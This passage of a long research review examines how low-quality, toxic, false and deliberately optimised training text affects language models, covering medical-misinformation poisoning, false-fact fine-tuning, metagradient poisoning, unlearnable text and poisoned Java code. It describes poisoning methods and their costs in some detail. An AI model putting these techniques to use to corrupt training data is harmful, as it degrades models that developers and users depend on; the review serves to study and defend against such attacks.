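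Training on one third rewritten pages and two thirds raw text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than training on raw text alone, at least with large amounts of data. The best share of clearly rewritten text was consistently about 30%. A rewritten page contains few facts that its original lacked, so text can clearly help training even when it teaches the model almost nothing new about the world.

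Training only on textbooks led to a notably higher loss than training on raw web text, and so did a mixture with 67% textbooks. With 33% textbooks, a 1-billion-parameter model did better than with raw web text once it had trained on about 20 billion tokens. Kang and colleagues say the textbook results largely match the predictions of model collapse, but the 33% result is hard to explain that way. The higher loss at 67% may also come from textbooks displacing real text, since the model saw only a third as much of it and no control was trained on that third alone.

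These results suggest that fluent machine-written text does less harm than noise at a similar share. In Subramanyam and colleagues' experiments, a 30% share of half-scrambled documents did slightly more harm than displacement could explain. A similar share of machine-written textbooks eventually lowered the loss in Kang and colleagues' experiments. However, the two studies used different models and test texts, and Kang and colleagues measured only loss over a single round of training, so they could have missed damage to rare knowledge or reasoning.

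Exact copies seem to do more harm than rewritten ones. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) studies the harm from repeating whole documents, and describes an earlier experiment by Hernandez and colleagues in which repeating a small part of the training data raised the loss on new text. The harm did not grow steadily with repetition, which fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that constantly repeated junk was harmless.

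### Text from anti-crawler generators

Some website owners respond to aggressive crawlers by serving them endless generated pages. In *Autopoison*, an inconclusive student project at Ohio State University, Theis and Wijesooriya tested such text. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 documents, adjusting only 0.275% of its parameters. In some documents, they replaced a fifth of the text with the output of a Markov chain, a simple program that picks each word or character based on the few before it.

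One model was trained on data in which half of the documents had been altered, so that about 10% of all the text was generated. After 10 passes through the data, its loss on ordinary text was 2.435 nats, compared with 2.427 for the clean model. After 40 passes, it had the lower loss, at 2.563 compared with 2.580. The project also lists perplexities above 100,000, but a loss of 2.43 corresponds to a perplexity of about 11, so something is wrong with at least one of the measures. Theis and Wijesooriya conclude that they could not establish whether the text works as poison.

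AI Labyrinth, a tool from the internet company Cloudflare, leads crawlers through machine-written pages checked for correctness. These pages may waste a crawler's time, but Kang and colleagues' results suggest that accurate machine-written prose is unlikely to damage a model trained on it.

### Toxic text that helps

People may also call text bad for reasons that have little to do with its value in training. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on C4 and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for offensive content, in steps of 5% up to 25%. They kept the amount of C4 the same, so the 4chan posts did not displace any of it. They trained two models with different seeds at each proportion of 4chan data.

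Moderate amounts of 4chan text raised scores on MMLU, a broad four-choice exam. This is weak evidence of better general ability, because a model this small, trained on 20 to 26 billion tokens, probably scores close to chance. The evidence about toxicity is stronger. Models trained on more 4chan text were better at recognising toxic language, and simple classifiers that detected toxicity from the models' internal activity were about one percentage point more accurate on average.

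The models trained on 4chan text also wrote more toxic text by default, but Li and colleagues could suppress this more effectively by adjusting the models' internal activity while they wrote. With this adjustment, models trained on some 4chan text were less toxic than a model trained on none, though the benefit shrank at the highest shares of 4chan text. They argue that when a model has seen few examples of toxicity, its representation of toxicity overlaps with other concepts, so suppressing it also disturbs unrelated abilities. They also cite Longpre and colleagues, who found that filtering toxic pages out of pretraining data lowered performance on most kinds of question answering.

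### What removing low-quality text gains

Developers filter web text heavily, and a model trained on the filtered text usually does better for the same training budget. Part of that gain comes from replacing useless pages with better ones. In Wang and colleagues' experiment on the Pile, this replacement would account for roughly two thirds of the reduction in training steps, so at most a third could come from removing text that harms the model.

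Kang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Their raw web text was unfiltered, and rewriting it in clear prose resembles an aggressive clean-up. A model trained only on the rewritten text did no better than one trained only on the raw pages, though it should have if the raw pages were harmful. A mix of the two worked better than either alone. Replacing a third of the rewritten text with raw pages lowered the loss, so those pages must have contributed something useful.

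The value of a text depends heavily on what it is mixed with. If each token had a fixed value, a rewritten token would have to be worth 13 to 28 raw ones for a mixture with one third rewritten text to match 5 to 10 times as much raw text. Yet rewritten text alone was worth no more than raw text. The mixture probably did better because raw pages supply variety and rewritten ones supply clarity, and a model needs both.

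Whether a poor page is worth keeping also depends on the model. Mohri and colleagues found that even shuffled web pages helped their larger models when training was long enough, so intelligible but dull pages could well help too. A developer with a small budget still has good reason to filter them out.

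## Does fluent but false text make a model worse?

A model trained on false text might repeat the falsehoods, and it might also become less capable at everything else. There is strong evidence that models repeat falsehoods, and in one experiment they did so when only a tiny share of the training text was false. The evidence for a wider loss of capability is weak, mainly because training on true text in the same way does about as much damage.

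### Medical misinformation in pretraining

Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University published the best-known experiment in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They worked with the Pile, a collection of training text, and chose 60 medical topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, these topics appear more than 14 million times in the Pile, in about 4.5% of its documents. The researchers used GPT-3.5, an older chatbot model, to write convincing false articles, then substituted these for 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields. Models trained on the altered collections produced more misinformation about the targeted topics. They also made more harmful statements about medical subjects that the false articles did not cover.

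The team then lowered the share of misinformation to look for a safe level. In the most quoted test, they replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation, using 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports a 4.8% increase in harmful content, and TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. The study found no lower bound, as Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* points out, so even smaller shares might do harm.

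The 4.8% could be a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. A relative increase would mean the share of bad answers rose from about 6.7% to 7%, and detecting that would take about 100,000 answers from each model. A rise of 4.8 percentage points would mean the share roughly tripled, from a little over 2% to 7%, and about 300 answers from each model would be enough to detect it. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team is based, reports a "significantly greater risk of medical harm" at this poison rate, which makes the larger effect more likely.

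Even a share of 0.001% could matter because the effect, by the formula for $w(x)$ given earlier, depends on how many true documents address the same point, not on the total size of the collection. The Pile contains about 230,000 references to an average topic on the list, so the false articles were probably a small minority even among pages about vaccines. But most pages that mention a vaccine don't discuss the particular danger alleged in a false article, so there may have been few true documents on that point to outweigh the false ones.

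Alber and colleagues estimate that a similar attack on Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. This extrapolation assumes that the same share of false text in the training data would do the same harm in a much larger model.

### Why the medical benchmarks missed it

The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks in the study. One likely reason is that few questions touch on the poisoned claims, as in the earlier rare-disease example.

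The form of the test probably matters too. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the *Nature Medicine* study found the extra harm in text that the models wrote in response to adversarial prompts. A model may rank the correct answer first when a test lists the options and still write something false when it completes a sentence. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, saw this in models trained on false statements about capital cities. Some models wrote the false capital even though they gave the true one a higher probability when the test listed both. No model wrote the true capital while giving the false one a higher probability.

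The benchmark results therefore cannot show that a model is safe to ask about vaccines. They suggest that its general medical knowledge was largely intact, although similar scores are weaker evidence of this than an equivalence test would be.

Prompt engineering and instruction tuning did not undo the damage, so Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's answers instead. Their program compares the medical claims in an answer with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of accepted links between medical terms, such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines that figure with the share of warnings that are correct, was 85.7%, which implies that about one warning in five was a false alarm.

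The program works with any model and runs on ordinary computers. But it only screens answers and doesn't change the model. It also depends on an up-to-date graph, and TechSpot notes that even curated medical databases contain outdated treatments.

### False facts in continued pretraining

Alber and colleagues mixed false articles into a broad training collection. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026; first released in October 2025) instead continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 facts. Each fact had one plausible false version, such as Marseille as the capital of France or 8 as the square root of 49. The statements imitated encyclopedias, news reports, academic prose, forum posts and social media.

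During this stage, the models trained only on these statements, of which 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% were false versions. A poison rate of 10% therefore means about nine true statements for every false one on the same facts.

With 10% poison, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% with 50% poison and to more than 55% with 90% or 100%, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. Typically, another 25–35% of answers matched neither version, whatever the poison rate. (The paper's abstract gives the figure of over 55% for 50% poison as well, but the detailed results do not support this.)

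In these results, the models roughly reproduced the frequencies of true and false claims in their training text. With 10% poison, the 3-billion-parameter model gave 64% true answers and 8% false ones. Of the answers that matched either the true or the false version, 11% were false, almost the same as the false share of the training text.

However, most of these facts had surely appeared many times in the models' original pretraining data. If every document had equal influence, that earlier text would have outweighed the new text, which came to at most about 12 million tokens. The most recent training text evidently has much more influence, as it did in the brain-rot study. The experiment therefore shows what could happen if a developer updated a model using a narrow, unreliable source, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of the same statements scattered through trillions of tokens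 of pretraining.

On individual questions, a model tended to keep the correct answer through a long stretch of training and then switch to the false one within a few checkpoints. With 100% poison, a visible shift appeared after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps.

Churina and colleagues also looked for the part of the model that produces the false answer. The 3-billion-parameter model processes text in 36 successive layers. With at least 50% poison, the preference for false answers appeared mainly in layers 25 to 36, and was strongest with 100%. Replacing internal states of a poisoned model with those of a clean one restored the correct answer in up to 56.8% of cases. The researchers suggest that poisoning mostly disrupts the last steps of processing and leaves much of the stored knowledge in place. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the last layers are closest to the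 output, so inserting a clean state there would tend to restore the clean answer wherever the damage began.

### How many false statements it takes

Krestnikov's mathematics experiments show the effect of the balance between true and false text more clearly, because those models were trained from scratch. When a consistent false rule produced 60% of the solutions, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons. When it produced 80% of the solutions, they preferred the false one in 90% of comparisons.

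Random errors did much less harm. With two random errors for each correct solution, a model with 86 million parameters still gave the correct solution 45% of the total probability, compared with the 33% it would have given by copying the proportions in its training data. With four errors, the correct solution kept 36%, compared with 20%. The errors shared the other 64%, so on average the correct solution was still more probable than any one of them.

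These ratios favour campaigns that repeat the same claims in many places, such as the Pravda network of websites, which a later section covers.

The style of a false document probably also matters. Krestnikov kept style constant, but cites *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao, Huang and Chen, 2024), which found that models faced with conflicting claims follow the more formal and better written version. This fits the earlier results on source labels, in which a web address alone changed how well a model answered. A false claim would then do more harm in text that passes for expert writing than in a careless forum post.

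A claim's plausibility seems to matter little when a model is trained on it often enough. Tian and Rizoiu in effect ran the capital-of-France experiment that Mohri and colleagues had imagined, using eight models with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters. They continued training each model on text that included 1,000 false statements per country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". The models then assigned a higher probability to the false capital than to the true one in 95.8% to 100% of tests.

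Earlier knowledge also gave little protection in the *Layer of Truth* experiments, where models' beliefs about familiar, concrete facts shifted further than their beliefs about specialised ones. The rare-disease example would suggest the opposite, and Churina and colleagues do not explain the result. Nobody seems to have compared plausible and absurd claims at the same low dose, where a difference is most likely to show.

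### From answers to decisions

A model that gives a false answer when asked directly may still use the correct fact elsewhere. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with a game called *Guess the Capital*, in which a program must find a country's capital among eight city cards. The program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and picks the card that best fits the answers. The questions overlap enough that the program still finds the capital if any one answer is wrong. Because the program follows a fixed rule, only the model's answers can change its choice.

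The control models were trained on the same text with the true capitals in place of the false ones. The table shows five of the eight models.

| Model | Prefers false capital when asked directly | False card picked in game, after true training | False card picked, after false training | Game accuracy, after true training | Game accuracy, after false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
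| Qwen2.5 3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |

In the direct test, the false capital seemed to have almost completely replaced the true one, but the program picked the false card in only a small minority of games. The program's tolerance of errors explains only part of this gap. On single questions that separated the two capitals, the smallest model favoured the answer matching the false capital 42.4% of the time, compared with 27–29% for clean models. The models seem to have learned the falsehood mainly in the form they read it in.

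Accuracy in the game also fell by more than the increase in false choices can explain. Gemma's accuracy dropped 26.4 points, but it chose the false card only 10.3 points more often. If some answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, together they can point to a third city. An evaluator who looked only for the planted falsehood would miss these errors.

Passing the direct test did not guarantee sound decisions either. With 500 false statements per country instead of 1,000, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but these cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the program switched from the true card to the false one. The model's margin of preference for the true answer had fallen from 18.4 nats per token to 0.15, and the direct test records only which answer the model prefers, not how strongly. Later training on the true facts restored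 the correct answers but not the decisions that depended on them.

Tian and Rizoiu also tested a real piece of misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had taken legal action against 183 people but charged only 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on text that included 100 passages from the false posts, which made up 1.76% of the tokens. They trained separate models on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text.

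Each model then wrote about the fires in response to 12 prompts, and the researchers repeated the experiment with three random seeds. Models trained on the false posts claimed there were arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 false claims came in response to the ten prompts that did not mention arson. Models trained on the false posts made between 2 and 8 false claims per seed, out of 12 answers, while no seed produced more than one in either control.

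The models often repeated the arson story without the number 183. In another test, posts that gave the correct number, 24, but described the cases as arrests still led models to make false claims about arrests. Checking a model's answers for a false number would not catch these errors.

### Effects on other abilities

Churina and colleagues report that false facts also damaged the models' common sense. They tested this with HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most likely continuation of an everyday situation. They also used TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and a set of logic problems. The table gives percentage scores averaged over seven or eight checkpoints.

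| Model and share of false statements | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before the extra training | 52.9 | 24.2 | 86.0 |
| 3B, 10% | 37.9 | 23.6 | 80.9 |
| 3B, 50% | 36.7 | 25.5 | 79.0 |
| 3B, 90% | 39.6 | 25.0 | 80.2 |
| 3B, 100% | 40.8 | 23.9 | 80.4 |
| 7B, before the extra training | 57.9 | 25.8 | 47.2 |
| 7B, 10% | 31.4 | 25.5 | 77.8 |
| 7B, 50% | 30.9 | 25.9 | 81.4 |
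| 7B, 90% | 31.9 | 25.7 | 73.3 |
| 7B, 100% | 36.5 | 24.6 | 78.0 |

Falsehood does not seem to be the main cause of the large fall on HellaSwag. Churina and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on true statements alone, and its HellaSwag score had dropped by 15 to 17 points late in training. The poisoned models of that size lost 12 to 16 points on average. They describe the clean model's drop as much milder, which these figures contradict. Models trained on 100% poison also had higher average scores than those trained on 10%, whereas the harm should have grown with the poison rate if the false statements were responsible.

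The 7-billion-parameter model lost more, 21 to 27 points, but it had no clean control. The false text may have contributed to the loss, or the training may have disturbed the larger model more.

The 7-billion-parameter model's gain in logic is equally hard to interpret, because it started at 47.2%, far below the smaller model's 86.0%. A score that low suggests a problem with the test, for example that the model did not give its answers in the expected format, and any further training might have fixed that. Churina and colleagues instead suggest that poisoning weakens semantic associations that interfere with formal reasoning. The smaller model's logic score fell slightly after poisoning, but by less than the clean model's did at its worst checkpoint.

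The paper reports extremely high statistical significance for many of these changes, but its tests wrongly treat checkpoints from one training run as independent measurements.

With longer training, the models also lost the ability to explain their answers. They repeated phrases endlessly or produced forum-style chatter. This happened even with 10% poison, so the cause is more likely to be prolonged training on short texts about a few facts than the falsehoods themselves. With 100% poison, models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters also did much worse on Garak, a set of tests for security weaknesses and false claims. There was no clean control for Garak either.

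Tian and Rizoiu provide the best test of whether false facts reduce general ability, because they compared false and true training on 14,042 questions from MMLU, the broad four-choice exam. They used Qwen3.5 9B and separated the total change in accuracy into two parts:

$$A_{\text{false}} - A_{\text{start}} = (A_{\text{true}} - A_{\text{start}}) + (A_{\text{false}} - A_{\text{true}})$$

Here $A_{\text{start}}$ is accuracy before the extra training, and the other two are accuracy after true and after false training.

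| Subject of the false statements | Total change (points) | Change shared with true training | Additional change after false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | −4.4 | −4.1 | −0.3 |
| The spleen | −8.0 | −7.8 | −0.2 |

The model trained on a false fact about the spleen lost 8 points of general ability, but comparison with the control shows that almost all of this loss came from continued training on narrow text, whether true or false. For the capitals, the 95% interval for the additional change from the false text runs from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 0.2. The interval accounts for the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs, so it doesn't completely rule out a somewhat larger loss.

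The averages might hide damage close to the poisoned subject. Compared with the original model, accuracy on anatomy fell by 15.6 points after training on false statements about the spleen and by 10.4 after training on false capitals. For college medicine, the losses were 9.2 and 0.6 points. This seems to fit the finding of Alber and colleagues that training on vaccine and other medical misinformation made models less reliable on medical topics the misinformation did not mention. But Tian and Rizoiu do not give these subject scores for models trained on true statements, which may have lost just as much. In the *Layer of Truth* experiments, training on English falsehoods also led models to give fewer correct answers in Russian, though the new errors were more often vague or unrelated answers than the planted ones.

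False text may do broader damage if it teaches a method instead of a fact. A wrong rule for solving equations can spoil the answer to every equation, while a wrong capital affects questions about one country. In Krestnikov's experiments, a consistent false rule harmed problem-solving much more than random errors did. It is still unknown whether prose that consistently reasons badly would have a similar effect on a large model. The most direct test of general degradation would be to pretrain matched models, one with a large share of varied false prose and the other with the same amount of varied true prose, but no one seems to have done this.

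## Can text be optimised so that learning from it does harm?

The experimenters in the previous sections made random, empty or false text and measured its effect on a model. None of them searched for the text that would do the most damage. In the strongest form of data poisoning, an attacker uses a computer to run that search and keeps the candidates that would most harm the trained model.

### A problem inside a problem

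Researchers write the attacker's task as a two-level problem. The developer looks for the parameters θ with the lowest training loss on everything collected. The attacker chooses the poison $D_p$ beforehand, so that those parameters will have the highest possible clean loss:

$$\max_{D_p \in \mathcal{C}} \; L_{\text{clean}}\big(\theta^*(D_p)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(D_p) = \arg\min_{\theta} \; L_{\text{train}}(\theta;\, D_c \cup D_p)$$

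$D_c$ is the clean text, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of poisons the attacker could use, such as all those that make up at most 1% of the tokens and read like ordinary prose. Researchers call such attacks indiscriminate because they aim to lower performance on all ordinary inputs.

A model with one parameter shows how the two levels fit together. Suppose it learns the average of some measurements, the true average is 0, and the attacker supplies 1% of the data, all with the value $x$. Training solves the inner problem and gives the answer $0.01x$. The outer problem is easy, since a larger $x$ always does more harm. If the developer discards every value above 3, the attacker's best choice is 3, and the answer is wrong by only 0.03.

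Even perfectly optimised text would do little harm to the ideal learner described earlier, because the limit on that learner's extra loss holds for any poison. Optimised text can do more harm only by exploiting the ways real training falls short of that ideal.

### Why the search is hard for language models

For a language model, the inner problem is an entire training run. To improve the poison step by step, the attacker needs to know how the final loss would change if one training example changed slightly. This quantity is called a metagradient. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that computing it directly would take terabytes of storage even for a toy model that recognises handwritten digits.

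Their own algorithm saves a few copies of the model during training and repeats parts of the run to recover the rest. By their formulas, computing one metagradient for a run of 100,000 steps would require roughly 50 saved copies instead of 100,000, and about six runs' worth of training. The attacker needs a new metagradient for every round of improvement.

Metagradients of ordinary training are also often infinite or useless, because the result of a run doesn't change smoothly with the data. Engstrom and colleagues had to modify the training procedure before their method worked.

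Text is also harder to optimise than images because words are discrete. A program can make a pixel 1% brighter, but it can't move a word 1% of the way from "boils" to "freezes". *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) lists this discreteness among the special problems of text. *Make Text Unlearnable* (2023) adapted a two-level method from images and used gradients only as a guide to which words to swap. Swapping words can easily change the meaning or make the text sound odd.

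An attacker on the open web also doesn't know the developer's model, training settings or other data, which are all part of the inner problem. The attacker doesn't control the later stages of training either, and these can dilute the poison.

### From simple classifiers to deep networks

Early attacks of this kind targeted simple models. In 2012, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov attacked support vector machines, programs that sort items into two classes by finding the best boundary between them. The inner problem for such a model has a single best solution, so the outer problem is much easier to solve. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang showed in 2018 that optimised poison could get past data cleaning. In principle, an attacker who knows the cleaning rule can treat it as one more limit on the poison, like the limit of 3 in the example above.

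Deep networks, the many-layered models behind modern AI, proved much more robust. According to Engstrom and colleagues, it was difficult even to lower a network's accuracy by more percentage points than the percentage of data poisoned. When they tested the best earlier attack on an image classifier, poisoning 2.5% of the training images cost it less than one point. (The inventors of that attack had reported a larger drop, but with pixel values that no real image could have.)

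Engstrom and colleagues did far better with metagradients. They let the attack alter 1,000 of the 40,000 training images, again 2.5%, from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Accuracy on clean test images fell from 92% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches when it trains on clean images. The poison also worked on an ordinary training procedure, without the modifications that made the metagradients usable, but accuracy fell less, from 92.8% to 82.6%.

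The earlier attack displaced just as many clean images and did almost no harm, so displacement cannot explain a fall of this size. An ideal learner's extra loss at this poison rate would average at most 0.025 nats per image. The experiment is therefore good evidence that optimised examples can have strongly negative value for a real network, far beyond what the bound for an ideal learner suggests.

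But the accuracy result is for images, and the setup favoured the attacker. The attack used the developer's own training data and procedure, and the poisoned images could look like anything, however unnatural. Engstrom and colleagues mention poisoning internet text only as a possible future use of their method.

### Text that spoils fine-tuning

The closest experiments with text come from researchers who want to protect writing from unauthorised use. They alter a text so that people can still use it, but a model fine-tuned on it does badly at the task it should have learned. They call the result unlearnable text.

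Many of these methods plant a shortcut. If every favourable film review in the training set contains the same rare word, a model can learn to look for that word rather than recognise praise. Its training loss falls normally, but the shortcut is useless for real reviews, which don't contain the word.

*Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (Java, Shahid and Agarwal, 2024) chooses such words from simple counts, without calculating their effect on any model. Training on the altered film reviews left five of six models less accurate than they had been before fine-tuning. Across all three datasets, this happened in 9 of 18 cases. On one collection of tasks, Llama 3.1 8B gained 31.3 points from clean fine-tuning, 20.3 when the text contained random words in the same positions, and 12.5 when it contained the selected words. Selecting the words therefore accounts for less than half of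 the lost improvement, since random words caused the rest.

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) come much closer to optimised prose that looks human in *TextCloak*. They trained a language model to rewrite questions while leaving the answers unchanged. For each batch of rewritten questions, they fine-tuned a second model for a single step and tested it on clean questions. The rewriter received a higher reward the worse the second model did, with penalties for lost meaning or unnatural wording. This method tackles the two-level problem directly, but uses one training step in place of the full run.

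Human and machine judges rated the fluency of the rewritten questions at 2.94 on a three-point scale, and the originals at 2.93. In one mathematics problem, the only change shown is an added phrase that hints at a step of the solution. A model that learns to rely on such hints would do worse on real questions, which lack them.

The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3 8B, averaged over three random seeds.

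| Test | Before fine-tuning | After clean text | After optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 78.7% | 91.9% | 37.7% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 63.6% | 67.3% | 41.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.0% | 80.2% | 72.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad exam) | 36.3% | 49.1% | 39.9% |
| RACE (reading) | 76.6% | 89.3% | 83.8% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 20.7% | 38.5% | 34.5% |
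| Average | 58.3% | 69.4% | 51.7% |

The model scored much lower on the school science and medicine tests after training than before. Its score on the programming test also dropped slightly, but that test had only 32 problems, so the drop isn't meaningful. On the other three tests, the model still learned something useful from the altered text.

Some of the results with other models are hard to interpret. Adding five random tokens to the end of each question cut Qwen3 14B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 55.6% to 12.3%, a bigger drop than the optimised text caused. Phi-4, a capable model, scored 18.6% on the four-choice science test before any fine-tuning, although guessing would score about 25%. It probably gave its answers in the wrong format, which may also explain some of the low scores after training on altered text.

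The search also seems far from finding the most harmful text. A perfect search would do at least as well with fewer restrictions, but when Zhao and colleagues dropped the requirement to preserve meaning, the text became less harmful, and accuracy on the science test rose from 42.7% to 73.0%. They suggest that the requirement steers the rewriter away from exploiting flaws in the reward.

### Code that still runs

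Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Train in Vain*, poison Java code by adding short fragments that don't change what the program does, so it still works, unlike the faulty code that Poison Fountain offers to crawlers. Apache Commons Lang, a large real-world library, passed all 57,764 of its tests after they poisoned 10% of its functions. The fragments come from a pool of templates, and nobody calculated their effect on training, so this is not optimisation in the strict sense.

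They fine-tuned several models on 100,000 Java functions and tested them on 164 programming tasks. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B solved 31% of the tasks before fine-tuning and 38% after training on clean code. With 10% of the functions poisoned, it solved 20%. The damage grew at 50% and again at a nominal 100%, which was actually about 80% because the remaining functions had no safe place for a fragment. Poisoning 1% of the functions was enough to bring another model, StarCoderBase 1B, back to about its score before fine-tuning.

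If performance returns to its starting level, the model has gained nothing from fine-tuning, which may be enough for someone who wants to protect a dataset. The model's existing ability is damaged only if performance falls below that level. The table shows the two effects separately, in percentage points. Xiao and colleagues poisoned 10% of the functions in these runs, while the other two teams altered all or nearly all of the training text.

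| Study, model and test | Before | After clean text | After altered text | Gain cancelled | Ability lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, film reviews | 72.9 | 96.7 | 82.0 | 14.7 | 0 |
| Java and colleagues, Mistral 7B Instruct, film reviews | 94.7 | 97.0 | 74.0 | 2.3 | 20.7 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3 8B, average of six tests | 58.3 | 69.4 | 51.7 | 11.1 | 6.6 |
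| Xiao and colleagues, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, Java tasks | 31 | 38 | 20 | 7 | 11 |
| Xiao and colleagues, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, MBPP | 31 | 41 | 16 | 10 | 15 |
| Xiao and colleagues, CodeLlama 7B, Java tasks | 29 | 31 | 23 | 2 | 6 |
| Xiao and colleagues, CodeLlama 7B Instruct, Java tasks | 30 | 38 | 30 | 8 | 0 |

Some of the losses in the last column are doubtful. CodeLlama's 6-point loss is about 10 tasks, which could be chance, and with more random sampling the poisoned version did as well as the original. On MBPP, the second programming test, the original DeepSeek-Coder's listed score rises from 31% with one attempt to 52% with five, at a setting where every attempt should be identical, so something is probably wrong with that baseline.

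The poisoned models also copied the fragments into their own programs. In DeepSeek-Coder's answers at 10% poison, 415 of the 435 occurrences of one kind of fragment were in programs that failed. The model may therefore have kept much of what it had learned about Java but also learned to insert fragments that break its programs.

To test the cause, Xiao and colleagues put the same fragments inside branches of the code that never run because their condition is always false. At 10% poison, the model then solved 38% of the tasks, as many as after clean training. They conclude that the fragments do harm only when they are in code that runs. The earlier results on source labels suggest another explanation, that the always-false condition marks the fragment as a separate kind of text, so the model can learn it without it affecting the rest of what the model learns.

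All three teams tested the models only on the kind of task the altered text covered. They did not check whether, for example, training on spoiled medical questions also makes a model worse at mathematics. Even the clearest losses are therefore evidence of damage to particular skills, not of general degradation.

### Paraphrase, new models and more training

Many attempts to clean unlearnable text leave at least some of its effect intact. Zhao and colleagues found that their rewritten questions still worked after paraphrasing. The most effective defence was adversarial training, which teaches a model to handle disturbed inputs. The rare words that Java and colleagues inserted were less durable. Random synonyms and spelling mistakes raised Llama's gain from 12.5 to 18.5 points, though clean text with the same changes gave 29.4. When Xiao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rewrite poisoned code,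 it removed the poison from only 6% of the samples. An automatic detector caught 54% of the poisoned functions but also discarded 43% of the clean ones, so the poison rate fell only from 10% to 8.2%.

The effect also carries over to other models, though unevenly. Zhao and colleagues optimised their text against Qwen3 8B, then tried it on other models, in 24 pairings of model and test. Fine-tuning on the altered text gave worse results than fine-tuning on clean text in all 24 pairings, and worse results than no fine-tuning in 10. The effect was weaker when fine-tuning updated all of a model's parameters instead of a small added set.

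Diluting the altered questions with clean ones hardly helped. In a training set of 1,000 examples, 20% altered questions cut accuracy on the science test from 91.2% to 40.8%, even though the other 80% were clean questions from a similar source. This is the most worrying result for a developer, because it suggests that a majority of clean text is not enough to prevent the harm. But 20% of a small fine-tuning set is a very large share by the standards of pretraining.

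Clean examples in the prompt may also be a remedy. He and colleagues cite evidence that these examples can counteract poison from fine-tuning, but Java and colleagues found the opposite. With eight clean examples, an untouched Llama model scored 60.4%, and one trained on Java and colleagues' altered text scored 36.2%, less than it scored without examples.

None of the three studies reports what happens if the damaged model goes on to train on clean text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that further pretraining on clean text weakened a backdoor somewhat. Damage from unlearnable text might fade too, or fade faster, because ordinary text constantly exercises the damaged skill but almost never contains a backdoor's trigger.

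### No demonstration in pretraining

No published study seems to show that optimised, human-looking prose causes general degradation in pretraining. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* trained models with up to 13 billion parameters from scratch, but it tested a backdoor rather than general degradation. Halder and colleagues used unoptimised gibberish or French as poison. Xiao and colleagues call the effect of their method on pretraining from scratch an open question.

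The fine-tuning results may not carry over to pretraining. A shortcut works in fine-tuning because the attacker knows which task the model will learn and can put a cue into a large share of the examples. Pretraining text covers a great many tasks, and for most of them the model would also read many examples without the cue. An attacker would need either to find a separate shortcut for each task or to write text that harms many abilities at once, and so far only the image experiment comes close to doing the latter.

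However, the lack of evidence does not strongly suggest that the attack is impossible. Calculating the best poison for even one realistic pretraining run would take an enormous amount of compute, so few researchers could have tried.

### Finding the documents that do harm

A developer can use similar mathematics in the opposite direction, to find documents that lower performance. This is called data attribution. The classic tool is the influence function, which estimates the effect of a document without retraining the model. For a single parameter, adding one document to $n$ others changes the loss on a test text by about

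$$\Delta L_{\text{test}} \approx -\frac{g_{\text{test}}\; g_{\text{doc}}}{n\,h}$$

The two $g$ terms are the slopes of the loss with respect to the parameter, first on the test text and then on the document, and $h$ is the curvature of the training loss at its minimum. As in the one-run Shapley method described in the first section, a document has negative value if the two slopes have opposite signs. If the slopes are 0.5 and −0.2, $h$ is 0.1 and there are 1,000 documents, the test loss rises by 0.001 nats.

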